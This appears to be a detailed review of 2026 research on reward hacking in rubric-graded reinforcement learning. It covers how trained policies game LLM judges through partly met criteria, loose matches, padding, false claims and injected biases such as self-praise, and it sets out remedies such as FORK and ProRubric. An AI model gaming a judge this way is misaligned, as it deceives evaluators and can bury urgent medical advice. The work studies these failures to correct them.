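The newly credited criteria have a total weight of 10, and the panel unanimously rejects one with a weight of 3, so the rate is 30%. The follow-up criterion doesn't count because the training judge had already credited it. Counting only new credits leaves out mistakes the judge was making before the policy changed. The side-effects criterion counts as a new credit but not as a wrong one, because one panel model accepts it. Under a majority vote, the rate would be 50%. Mahmoud and colleagues required unanimity because any one panel model can be wrong, and they regard their rates as lower bounds.

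The share of newly gained credits that are wrong has to be read alongside the scores, because it can rise without any increase in mistakes. Suppose the policy gains 60 correct credits and 40 wrong ones between two checkpoints, then 20 correct and 40 wrong between two later ones. The share rises from 40% to 67% because real improvement has slowed.

### Weak judges and declining scores

Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The training reward kept rising after the panel's score levelled off, so wrong credits increased both in total and as a share of new credits. Under the strong judge, the exploitation rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend, and the training reward and the panel's score rose together.

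Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that a stronger judge reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it. The steady rate under the strong judge is only weak evidence that hacking remained, since it is close to the 15% we would expect from ordinary mistakes, by the rough calculation above. If the policy had learned to exploit the strong judge, the rate should have risen.

Training with the weak judge still brought some real improvement on the rubric. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and was 0.36 at step 450. In science, it rose from 0.30 to 0.36 and ended at 0.35. These scores measure only the rubric criteria, and judges who compared the answers without a rubric rated the trained policies much less favourably.

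The medical policies showed a similar pattern on HealthBench, whose physician-written rubrics were not used in training. On a fixed set of 1,000 conversations graded by GPT-4.1, the policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The paper reports that this policy lost a quarter of its gain, but these scores give about a fifth. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step 450. The weak judge's reward alone would have given no reason to stop training at step 200.

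Larger policies had the same problem. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge, using policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The panel gave these policies higher scores, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

Yang and colleagues found a larger decline in newer models. They trained Qwen3 models on RubricHub with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference. In the medical run without their proposed remedy, the 8-billion-parameter model's reference score on a hard subset of HealthBench peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers kept rising, to 72%. In science, the reference score on a set of research questions fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

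One judge's scores fell while the other's rose, which can't be explained by the reference judge simply being stricter than GPT-4o-mini. That would explain only a constant gap between their scores. Late in the medical runs, about 40% of all criteria were credited by GPT-4o-mini but rejected by the reference judge, and for the 1.7-billion-parameter model the figure was 58%. The two experiments are not fully independent, because they share one author, a source of rubrics and the weak judge.

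### How far to trust the reference judges

Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the judges with medical and science experts, using about 3,200 expert verdicts in each field. The weak judge had macro-F1 scores of 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, while the panel's unanimous verdicts and the strong judge both scored just over 80 in each field. There is therefore little reason to assume that the panel is right when it disagrees with the strong judge, and the finding about the weak judge is more secure than the estimate of how much hacking remained under the strong one. However, the experts had graded answers from older GPT-4 models, and no one tested whether the panel remains as reliable on answers from a policy trained to score well with a judge.

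Three models that agree also provide less evidence than three independent opinions would. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared several kinds of judge on answers that people had graded. One was Jev, a model that outputs only a probability for each permitted verdict. On the answers where Jev was most confidently wrong, language-model judges repeated its verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same companies repeated these errors too. Most of this evidence comes from graded scales rather than pass-or-fail criteria, but it suggests that a unanimous panel can be wrong more often than its size implies. If so, the exploitation rate may miss mistakes that the panel shares with the training judge.

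In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that policies gamed judges that gave no written reasoning, at every size tested. Some policies trained with reasoning judges also learned to mislead the stronger reference judge.

Mahmoud and colleagues had only enough computing power for one run of each configuration, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between runs. The rise under the weak judge appeared in both fields and at all three policy sizes, which makes a chance result unlikely.

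### Three kinds of mistaken credit

The four main runs produced 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. For each case, Mahmoud and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the criterion and the explanations that the judges had written for their verdicts, and asked for one sentence on why the training judge had gone wrong. A smaller model then sorted the sentences into types. The examples here are invented:

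| Mistake | Share of cases | Criterion | What the response contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crediting a partly met requirement | 36.0% | Tells the patient to stop the tablets before surgery and when to restart them | Only the instruction to stop |
| Treating implied content as stated | 34.6% | States that the rash is not contagious | A remark that the patient can return to work tomorrow |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | States that the second vaccine dose is due after six months | A general passage about vaccine schedules |

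Nearly all the partly met requirements had two parts, and the response supplied only one. Lists with too few items made up 3% of all cases. Cases of implied content were split almost evenly between claims the response never made and claims that lacked a required reason or qualification. Most loose matches were on the right topic but did not contain the specific claim.

The judges had instructions to pass a criterion only if the response met every part of it, with an exception for lists of examples, but the weak judge often failed to apply this rule. Unclear instructions therefore don't explain why it credited partly met criteria. Grading many criteria at once probably wasn't the main cause either, since grading each medical criterion separately changed agreement with the human experts by less than 1.5 points.

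GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both judges. The proportions were also similar in medicine and science, and hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this to suggest that the mistakes reflect fundamental limits of checking rubrics rather than the weaknesses of a particular model.

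The rubrics could produce the same pattern. If a third of the criteria that are hard to judge have two parts, about a third of any judge's mistakes will probably involve partly met requirements. The researchers' classification method could also make the proportions look more stable than they are. They told GPT-5.4 to leave out the subject matter and describe only the logical failure, which makes medical and scientific mistakes sound alike. The types also overlap, because a recommendation without its required reason could count as partly met or as lacking support. If the classifying models consistently labelled such cases the same way, the proportions would look consistent too.

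Whichever explanation is right, using a stronger judge reduced all three kinds of mistake but eliminated none of them. Gupta and Joshi report that 18 judges had balanced accuracies ranging from 56% to 85% on the harder half of a set of disputed criteria. Guessing would score 50%.

The steady proportions also suggest that the policy wrote more material that nearly met the criteria, rather than relying on a single trick like the one-word answers in the instruction-following experiments. This kind of gaming is harder to notice because each answer can look like a reasonable attempt.

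### Adding a known bias

An ordinary judge has many flaws, and no one knows in advance which ones a policy will exploit or when. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore built CHERRL, a training environment in which the researchers choose the judge's flaw. They needed to know when gaming began, partly to test ways of detecting it.

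CHERRL uses two judges, both based on Qwen3.5-27B. One grades the response on its rubric as usual. The other checks only whether the response has a chosen feature, such as praise for its own quality. The training reward is

$$R_{\text{train}} = R_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

where $R_{\text{clean}}$ is the rubric score, and $b$ is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if not. In the main runs $\alpha$ is 0.5, so the feature earns half as much as a perfect rubric score. The clean score isn't free of bias, since an ordinary judge produces it, but it doesn't include the added bonus. Two of the researchers checked a sample from 24 training steps and differed from the clean score by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

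Wang and colleagues tested four biases, towards particular words, a warm tone, self-praise and a fixed three-part format. They trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two datasets, VerInstruct for instruction following and HealthBench for medicine.

They define the onset of gaming as the first step at which two measurements both pass a threshold. The first is the average difference between the training reward and the clean score. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, a difference of 0.10 means that a fifth of the responses earned the bonus. The second is the share of the highest-scoring responses that have the feature, according to simple text-matching rules. Both are averaged over five steps to smooth out brief jumps.

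Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, the researchers combined three thresholds for the reward difference (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with four for the share of top responses (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). They report the most common of the 12 resulting dates as the onset, along with the earliest and latest. The onset marks when the feature spread, whether or not the clean score fell. In the six runs with an onset, however, the clean score levelled off or declined afterwards while the training reward kept rising.

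### Onsets and damage

| Dataset and bias | Onset | Range across thresholds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench, words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct, tone | None | – | – |
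| HealthBench, format | None | – | – |

In most runs, the choice of threshold makes little difference to the onset. The exception is the format bias, whose onset varies by 142 steps depending on the threshold, because the feature spread gradually.

The bonuses harmed the skills that the training was meant to improve. Training on VerInstruct without a bonus raised the IFBench score from 31.7 to 33.3, but the score fell to 27.3 with the word or format bonus and to 23.7 with the self-praise bonus. Training on HealthBench without a bonus raised the score on that benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4. The word and tone policies kept part of this gain, scoring 44.4 and 43.2, while the self-praise policy dropped to 36.1. The self-praise bonus did the most damage on both datasets, although the policies found it last.

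A general benchmark could have missed this harm. On Arena-Hard, where a judge compares answers to varied requests, the self-praise policy trained on VerInstruct scored 10.5, slightly above the base model's 10.3 and well above the 8.5 of the policy trained without a bonus. Wang and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's judge may favour some of the same features that the bonuses reward.

### Why some biases take longer to find

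Wang and colleagues distinguish how soon a policy discovers a bias from how fast it then exploits it. They propose that discovery is quicker when the feature the bias rewards already tends to appear in good answers. Training on real quality then also makes the feature more common, which gives the policy more chances to earn the bonus.

They measure this tendency with an odds ratio, calculated over the first 60 steps, before any gaming had begun. If $B$ means that a response has the feature and $T$ that its clean score is above 0.5, then

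$$\mathrm{OR} = \frac{P(B \mid T)\,/\,(1 - P(B \mid T))}{P(B \mid \text{not } T)\,/\,(1 - P(B \mid \text{not } T))}$$

Suppose 40 of 100 good responses and 20 of 100 poor ones end with a warm phrase. The odds are 40 to 60 among good responses and 20 to 80 among poor ones, so the odds ratio is about 2.7. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both groups, and a ratio below 1 means it is more common in poor responses.

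Within each dataset, a lower odds ratio went with a later onset, as the proposal predicts. But each dataset has only three onsets, which would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six. Across the two datasets the order isn't perfect, since the word bias on VerInstruct has the highest ratio but only the third-earliest onset. The evidence is clearest for self-praise, which has a much lower ratio than the other features and a much later onset on both datasets.

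Further runs with different bonus sizes weaken the pattern. As expected, larger bonuses led to earlier onsets. For the word bias on HealthBench, raising $\alpha$ from 0.3 to 1 moved the onset from step 133 to step 70. But at both bonus sizes, the format bias on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than the word bias on HealthBench and a later onset, the reverse of the prediction. Wang and colleagues nevertheless say that the relationship holds at every bonus size. Comparing different datasets may be unfair to their proposal, but they varied the bonus size for only one bias from each dataset, so these runs can't be compared within a dataset.

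An odds ratio also doesn't show how common a feature is. Wang and colleagues suspect they saw no gaming in two settings because the features were too rare. The model seldom wrote warm closing phrases when following formal instructions, for instance, so it had little chance to learn that they earned a bonus. In these two runs, the training reward and the clean score stayed close throughout. The researchers expect that much longer training might lead to gaming, but did not test this.

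Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested the effect of rarity more directly, in mathematics. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with judges that sometimes accept empty or irrelevant responses as correct. For each of 14 kinds of bad response, they measured how often the policy produced it before reinforcement learning and how often the judge accepted it. They multiplied these two rates by the number of responses per step to get the expected number of wrongly rewarded responses, which they call exposure. At 256 responses per step, a bad response that the policy produces 4% of the time and the judge accepts half the time would earn about five rewards per step. One that the policy produces only 0.3% of the time would earn fewer than one, even if the judge accepts it 90% of the time.

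Policies exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The kind of response that the policy exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6, so a judge's worst flaw is not always the one that matters most in training. The more accurate judge was not always safer either. One judge was more accurate than the model it was derived from, but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems, compared with one of three for the original.

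The policy produced the bad responses by itself in only 19 of 174,760 samples, so Lyu and colleagues first taught it to produce them through examples. In three control runs without those examples, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. This fits Wang and colleagues' explanation for why two of their settings showed no gaming, although judging a short mathematical answer is much simpler than grading a medical rubric.

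Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where the judges accepted about a fifth of the policy's responses early in training, compared with about two-thirds on easy problems. GRPO rewards a response for scoring above its group's average, so a wrongly accepted response gained about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones.

### How fast exploitation grows

Once gaming began in CHERRL, it usually spread quickly. In five of the six runs, the rewarded feature became much more common within 100 steps of the onset. The exception was the format bias on VerInstruct, where the feature took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of responses. Changing the bonus size did not change this pace. On HealthBench, the feature that the word bias rewarded went from 20% to 60% of responses in 18 to 29 steps, depending on the bonus size.

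Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how hard each feature is to produce. When they asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature, it succeeded in 100% of attempts for the chosen words, about 99% for tone and 95% for self-praise, but only 66% for the format. The explanation is plausible, but it depends on a single slow bias on one dataset. Discovery and exploitation can also differ greatly in speed. The policies took more than 450 steps to discover the self-praise bonus, then exploited it quickly.

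## Can a model score higher and answer worse when the judge is accurate?

A policy can score higher when careful judges apply a rubric, yet write answers that the same judges like less when they compare them without it. Mahmoud and colleagues found this in their medical run with the strong judge, where the training reward and the panel's rubric score rose together. Later experiments support their explanation that the reward did too little to discourage false and unnecessary content. How much worse the answers appear depends heavily on the judges' instructions.

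### Judging with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel of three frontier models compare the trained policy's answers to 500 medical prompts with the base model's. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when it didn't. On 432 prompts, majority vote produced a clear winner both with and without the rubrics. The winners differed on 312 of these, and in 304 of those cases the panel chose the trained policy with the rubrics and the base model without them. The panel applied the rubrics itself, so the training judge's mistakes can't explain why the trained policy won when the rubrics were used.

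In the comparison without rubrics, each judge scored both answers from 1 (worst) to 7 (best) on five qualities, then gave an overall score that didn't have to be the average of the five. Under the instructions, a completeness score of 4 means the answer covers about half the relevant topics. The factual correctness score depends on the number of errors, with 7 for none, 5 for one or two, 3 for three or four and 1 for five or more. The judges saw each pair in both orders, to cancel any preference for the first or second answer.

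| Quality | Base model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Each of the three judges rated the trained policy higher on completeness and lower on factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality.

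A stronger training judge reduced the loss in quality. GPT-5.4 rated overall quality 2.26 points lower in medicine and 1.65 lower in science after training with the weak judge, but only 0.95 and 0.31 lower after training with the strong one. The science policy trained with the strong judge came closest to matching its base model, winning 37.6% of comparisons with it.

### Listing what should appear

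Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to the rubrics' criteria. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from the rubrics for 500 prompts. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based criteria 8.6%, with the rest unclassified. Almost half the weight went to criteria that require a specific assertion, such as that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy. Only 3.6% went to criteria that require the judge to check whether the answer's claims are true.

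They argue that this imbalance is hard to avoid. A rubric writer can list the facts, warnings and formatting that a good answer should contain, but can't list every way an answer could mislead or go off topic. The policy therefore gains by adding material that looks relevant, and loses little if some of it is wrong.

An invented rubric for a question about treating mild sunburn has about the same balance. A short answer to the question is accurate. A longer one covers more, but it also tells the user to burst any blisters and claims that a tan makes sunscreen unnecessary.

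| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises cooling the skin | 3 | Met | Met |
| Advises drinking water | 2 | Met | Met |
| Lists signs that call for a doctor | 2 | Met | Met |
| Names a suitable painkiller | 2 | Not met | Met |
| Explains how to prevent sunburn | 1 | Not met | Met |
| Contains no false statement | 1 | Met | Not met |
| **Reward** | | **0.73** | **0.91** |

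Every verdict is correct, yet the answer with harmful advice scores higher. A third false statement would not lower its score, because it has already failed the last criterion. The short answer would score higher only if that criterion had a weight above 3.

### Longer answers with more claims

During the strong-judge medical run, satisfaction of presence-based criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while satisfaction of absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Satisfaction rose most for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and a stock sentence about consulting a doctor can satisfy many of these criteria. For specific assertions, which require knowledge, it rose from 21.1% to 33.7%.

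The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. It made more factual claims, and more of them were incorrect.

Mahmoud and colleagues then examined whether these changes went together. They compared each prompt's results at eight points in training with that prompt's own average, because hard prompts tend to have both low rubric scores and many errors, which can hide a relationship between the two. Satisfaction of presence-based criteria correlated with length (0.53), the number of claims (0.44) and the number of incorrect claims (0.20), but its correlation with the share of claims that were incorrect was almost zero. Satisfaction of absence-based criteria was unrelated to length.

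This suggests that answers which covered more of the rubric contained more errors mainly because they made more claims. On the judges' scale, an answer with one error in 20 claims scores 5 for factual correctness, while one with three errors in 60 claims scores 3, though both have the same error rate. The scale seems reasonable for medical advice, since a patient can act on a false statement however many true ones surround it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a similar effect in conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Individual claims by GPT-5.5 were 23% more likely to be correct than those of its predecessor, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because they made more claims.

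The correlations can't establish the cause. Comparing each prompt with its own average removes differences in difficulty between prompts, but any two quantities that rise during training will still be correlated. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the evidence as correlational and suggest changing the weights or adding negative criteria as a next step.

### Rubrics written by physicians

HealthBench's physician-written rubrics are more balanced but still mostly describe what should appear, with 76.1% of the weight on presence-based criteria and 22.5% on absence-based ones. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the medical answers in Google's AI Overviews, counted the criteria in part of HealthBench instead of adding up their weights. Of 41,180 criteria, 12,218 (about 30%) described content to avoid, and the rest described content to show.

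Mahmoud and colleagues found the same pattern in a milder form when they tested the strong-judge medical policy on HealthBench prompts. Presence-based satisfaction rose from 40.6% to 49.3%, while absence-based satisfaction stayed near 71%. Completeness rose by 0.84 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.42 and overall quality by 0.24. On prompts where both methods gave a clear winner, the judges without rubrics preferred the trained policy 43% of the time, compared with 18% on the RubricHub prompts.

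The paper describes these smaller effects as consistent with HealthBench's better balance. But that balance can't explain the ratings, because the policy had trained on RubricHub's criteria in both cases and the judges who rated overall quality saw no rubric. The HealthBench prompts probably made the difference, since the policy's answers to them averaged only 3,444 characters.

Testing the effect of balance requires training on the HealthBench rubrics. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on them, with either GPT-4o-mini or the newer GPT-5.4-mini as the judge. The training reward rose while the score from three stronger judges fell. The stronger judges also applied rubrics, so the decline points to mistaken credit during training rather than to something missing from the criteria. When Fan and Yoon took responses that had earned credit for a criterion and deleted the content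 it required, GPT-5.4-mini still gave the credit 69.8% of the time. Because the judge was so lenient, the experiment can't show whether physicians' rubrics would have protected quality under accurate grading.

### Do the judges simply dislike long answers?

The instructions for the comparison without rubrics favoured concise answers. They included conciseness as one of the five qualities and required judges to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. A judge with other priorities might have preferred the trained policy's more complete answers.

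*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of how much the judge's instructions matter. Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same RubricHub data with several different rewards and had GPT-5.4 compare the results with the base model. One policy, whose answers averaged 6,748 characters, won 20.7% of comparisons under Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions and 88.6% under instructions from an earlier paper by Rezaei and colleagues. Ryu and colleagues left the policy trained with the standard rubric reward out of the second comparison, so that policy may not lose as badly under other instructions.

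The 78.4% preference for the base model therefore depends partly on how much the instructions valued brevity and accuracy. The decline in factual correctness is harder to attribute to a dislike of length, because the separate count of claims also showed more errors. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives another reason to doubt that length explains the whole decline. In its medical experiment, shorter answers recovered almost none of the lost quality, while regrouping the same criteria recovered a third.

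Rubrics have the opposite bias, since a longer answer has more chances to meet criteria that check whether something is present. OpenAI now adjusts its HealthBench scores for length. It estimated how much the score rises with length by running several of its models at different verbosity settings. It now subtracts 2.99 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and gives shorter answers a corresponding bonus. The deduction is 1.47 points for HealthBench Professional, a related test built around clinicians' work. It is only 0.20 points for the physician-consensus criteria, so length seems to help little when the criteria concern the main decision.

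Adjusting scores for answer length can reverse a ranking. GPT-5.1 scored 64.2 on HealthBench with answers averaging 4,222 characters, while GPT-5 scored 63.1 with answers averaging 2,904. After the adjustment, GPT-5 leads 57.7 to 50.9.

The same deduction removes most of the apparent progress of Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy. In the grading for which they also recorded length, the policy's HealthBench score rose 9.6 points, from 21.2 to 30.8 out of 100. Adjusted for length, it would rise only about 1.4 points, from about 20.8 to 22.2. This estimate is rough because OpenAI estimated the deduction from its own, much stronger models. The deduction also treats useful detail and padding alike, so it may remove some real improvement.

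### Changing the reward

Ryu and colleagues also tested the proposed cause directly by changing the reward. The standard reward measures what they call recall, the weighted share of the rubric that a response satisfies. They argue that it lacks a measure of precision, the share of the response's sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. GPT-5.4 graded the results on RubricHub's medical test prompts, using Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions for the comparison with the base model:

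| Training reward | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Wins against base (%) | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 2,432 |
| Standard rubric reward | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1 | 9,195 |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3 | 8,457 |
| More weight on absence-based criteria | 36.4 | 24.2 | 8.5 | 9,106 |
| New criteria at every training step | 38.7 | 26.8 | 10.6 | 8,736 |
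| FORK (recall and precision) | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0 | 3,533 |

The two general criteria required every part of a response to be necessary and every claim to be correct. In principle they covered what the rubrics had left out, but they barely helped. Absence-based satisfaction was even lower, at 34.0%, than in the base model (40.4%) or with the standard reward (37.2%).

One likely reason is that each general criterion gives a single pass-or-fail verdict on the whole response. Once a response fails for one unnecessary sentence, adding ten more doesn't lower its score on that criterion. If every response in a GRPO group fails a criterion, that criterion has no effect on their relative rewards, whatever its weight, which could also explain why increasing the weight of absence-based criteria did so little. The imbalance in weights is at most part of the cause, because correcting it doesn't help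 if the policy can't gain the extra points by improving gradually.

FORK, the reward that Ryu and colleagues propose, assesses each sentence instead. The judge first identifies which sentences help to meet each criterion. Every criterion has one unit of credit, which those sentences share equally, so repeating a point makes each repetition worth less. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the judge sets for the response. The judge also decides whether each sentence is correct. If $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall, the reward in its simplest form is their harmonic mean:

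$$r = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose all five sentences in the short sunburn answer are necessary and correct, but only eight of the 20 in the long one are. Their precision is then 1 and 0.4. Combining these with the rubric's recall values of 0.73 and 0.91 gives rewards of 0.84 and 0.56, so the short answer now scores higher. Each unnecessary or false sentence lowers the reward, so training has something to improve even when no response is perfect.

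The FORK policy kept about three-quarters of the standard reward's gain in recall. Its factual correctness rating was 4.81, close to the base model's 4.90 and well above the standard policy's 3.77, and its completeness was higher than that of either. Much of the benefit of rubric training therefore doesn't depend on padding or false claims. In science, a version of FORK with slightly more weight on recall won 61.5% of comparisons, while the standard policy won 38.6%. The second figure is very close to the 37.6% Mahmoud and colleagues found with a different training judge, and the agreement matters because they ran each configuration only once.

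The medical comparison probably exaggerates how bad the standard reward usually is. In an example from Ryu and colleagues, the policy answers the question, signs off as "Qwen", and then begins another answer, repeating this until the text breaks off. Its answers were also, on average, nearly as long as the 2,000-token limit allows. Mahmoud and colleagues' policy wrote much shorter answers and lost less often.

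FORK also trains for necessity and correctness, which are close to what the comparison instructions emphasise. It still won 84.8% of medical comparisons under the instructions from Rezaei and colleagues' paper, so its advantage over the base model doesn't depend on one prompt. However, no human experts compared the answers, and the results don't show how much necessity and correctness each contributed, because FORK rewards them together.

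Fan and Yoon's reward penalises faults across the whole response. It caps the rubric score at a rating of how well the response's claims are supported, then multiplies by $(1+Q)/2$, where $Q$ is the lowest of its ratings for relevance, coherence and concision. A response that meets every criterion but scores 0.6 for support, 0.5 for concision and higher for relevance and coherence would receive 0.45. Their full method improved scores on the hard subset of HealthBench by 2.46 to 3.19 points. It also revised the criteria, changed their weights and added a question-answering reward, so the gain can't be credited to the penalties alone.

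## Does adding up the criteria encourage gaming?

A weighted sum can encourage gaming because a response that misses the decisive criterion can make up the points on easier ones. In one medical experiment, regrouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the quality lost by training on the sum. Adding one missing criterion recovered almost as much. Stricter ways of combining criteria have failed in other experiments.

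### A higher score and a buried referral

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports the medical experiment, in which researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on RubricHub's medical prompts, with the usual weighted sum as the reward. They tracked two HealthBench scores, one for coverage of the conversation-specific criteria and one for appropriateness on the held-out physician-consensus criteria. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both, and a model from another company supplied the training reward.

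Averaged over three runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. When the researchers repeated the smaller model's training and tested it along the way, more than half of the fall in appropriateness came in the first 50 of 300 steps.

The average answer grew from about 3,000 to 11,700 characters. In one answer, the advice to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters. When one user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the policy's 10,890-character reply met neither of the two physician criteria. These required any emergency referral to be clear and direct, and the response to ask for missing context or give advice for the likely scenarios.

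Two judges also compared answers without a rubric. In comparisons with a clear preference, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the base model's medical answer 66% of the time and GPT-5.6-luna chose it 94% of the time, so the decline doesn't depend only on the physician criteria.

Mistaken credit probably contributed too. Scores from a judge in the training judge's model family showed a much larger gain in coverage (17.7 points) and a smaller loss of appropriateness (8.2 points). The share of physician criteria that this judge credited but DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected rose from 27.5% to about 45% during training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an imperfect reference, although it agrees with physicians almost as well as the average physician does (0.62 against 0.65 on a balanced F1 score).

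### What each criterion is worth

The researchers' explanation is that a sum gives the same credit for a criterion however hard it is to meet. Judging urgency correctly requires clinical reasoning, whereas adding a reminder to drink water is easy. If both have the same weight, the reminder is the easier way to gain reward.

Let $p_i$ be the probability that a response meets criterion $i$, $w_i$ its weight and $W$ the total weight. With positive weights, the expected reward under a sum is $\sum_i w_i p_i / W$. Under conjunctive aggregation, a group of criteria earns its combined weight $W_k$ only if the response meets all of them. If the criteria are independent, this happens with probability equal to the product of their $p_i$. Differentiating gives the value of a small improvement on criterion $i$:

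$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{w_i}{W} \ \text{ (sum)}, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{W}\prod_{j \in k,\; j \neq i} p_j \ \text{ (grouped)}$$

Suppose a rubric has ten criteria of equal weight, and three of them form a group that the policy meets with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. Under the sum, raising any of these probabilities by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the expected reward. Under grouping, raising the hard criterion's probability from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.024. That is more than four times the gain from raising an easy criterion's probability by the same amount, which is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.1, or about 0.005.

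Grouping gives little reward for improvement when the policy is weak at everything in the group. If all three probabilities were 0.2, raising one by 0.1 would add only 0.0012, about an eighth of what it would add under the sum. Grouping also gives the most reward for improving on whichever criterion the policy meets least often, which may not be the most important one. If the policy already recommends the ambulance but rarely mentions rest, a group containing both will mainly reward mentioning rest.

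The judge also recognises some criteria more reliably than others, so a criterion's influence depends on more than its weight in the rubric. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's reward gain as the difference between the judge's average score for responses that meet it and for responses that don't. Its effective weight is its stated weight multiplied by this gain. A criterion with weight 5 and gain 0.5 therefore has less influence than one with weight 3 and gain 0.9. For one judge's pass-or-fail verdicts, the gain averaged 0.71, with a standard deviation of about 0.37.

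Equalising the gains is not a reliable remedy. When Fan and colleagues did this by rescaling the same judge's raw scores, the share of answer sets it ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because dividing by a small gain magnifies the judge's errors on that criterion.

### Editing answers before training

If the weighted sum favours easy additions, the reward should show this before any training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited the base model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. It compared the weighted sum with a reward that groups the same criteria and with ProRubric, the paper's own method, which also rewrites the groups.

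| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase, keeping the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

When the criteria were added up, an answer could gain 7.3 points by mentioning a specific item and lose less than one point by dropping its most important advice. Changes of about one point mean little, since paraphrasing an answer changes its score by as much. Grouping the criteria eliminated the gain from mentioning a specific item.

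However, grouping did not make the key advice more valuable. Deleting it lowered the score by 0.8 points, about the same as under the sum, and by only 2.2 under ProRubric. The formula suggests that this is because losing the key advice doesn't further lower an answer's score if it already fails another criterion in the group. The main effect of grouping before training was to reduce the reward for padding.

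### Regrouping the same criteria

ProRubric uses a language model to sort each checklist into two to five groups, which follow the stages of a clinical consultation. The model rewrites each group as a short description of what a good answer achieves. Each description ends with a failure clause, a condition that fails the whole group whatever else the response contains, such as delaying urgent care. The judge gives one verdict per group, and each group has the combined weight of its criteria.

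One training prompt comes from a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric combines the prompt's 32 criteria into four groups: recognising an emergency (weight 59), possible causes (118), examination and tests (36) and clear communication (20). The reward still adds up the group scores, so an answer that fails to recognise the emergency can earn the other 174 of 233 points, or 75% of the reward. An answer that gives the right referral but leaves out advice about not eating or drinking gets no credit for the referral, because the whole emergency group fails.

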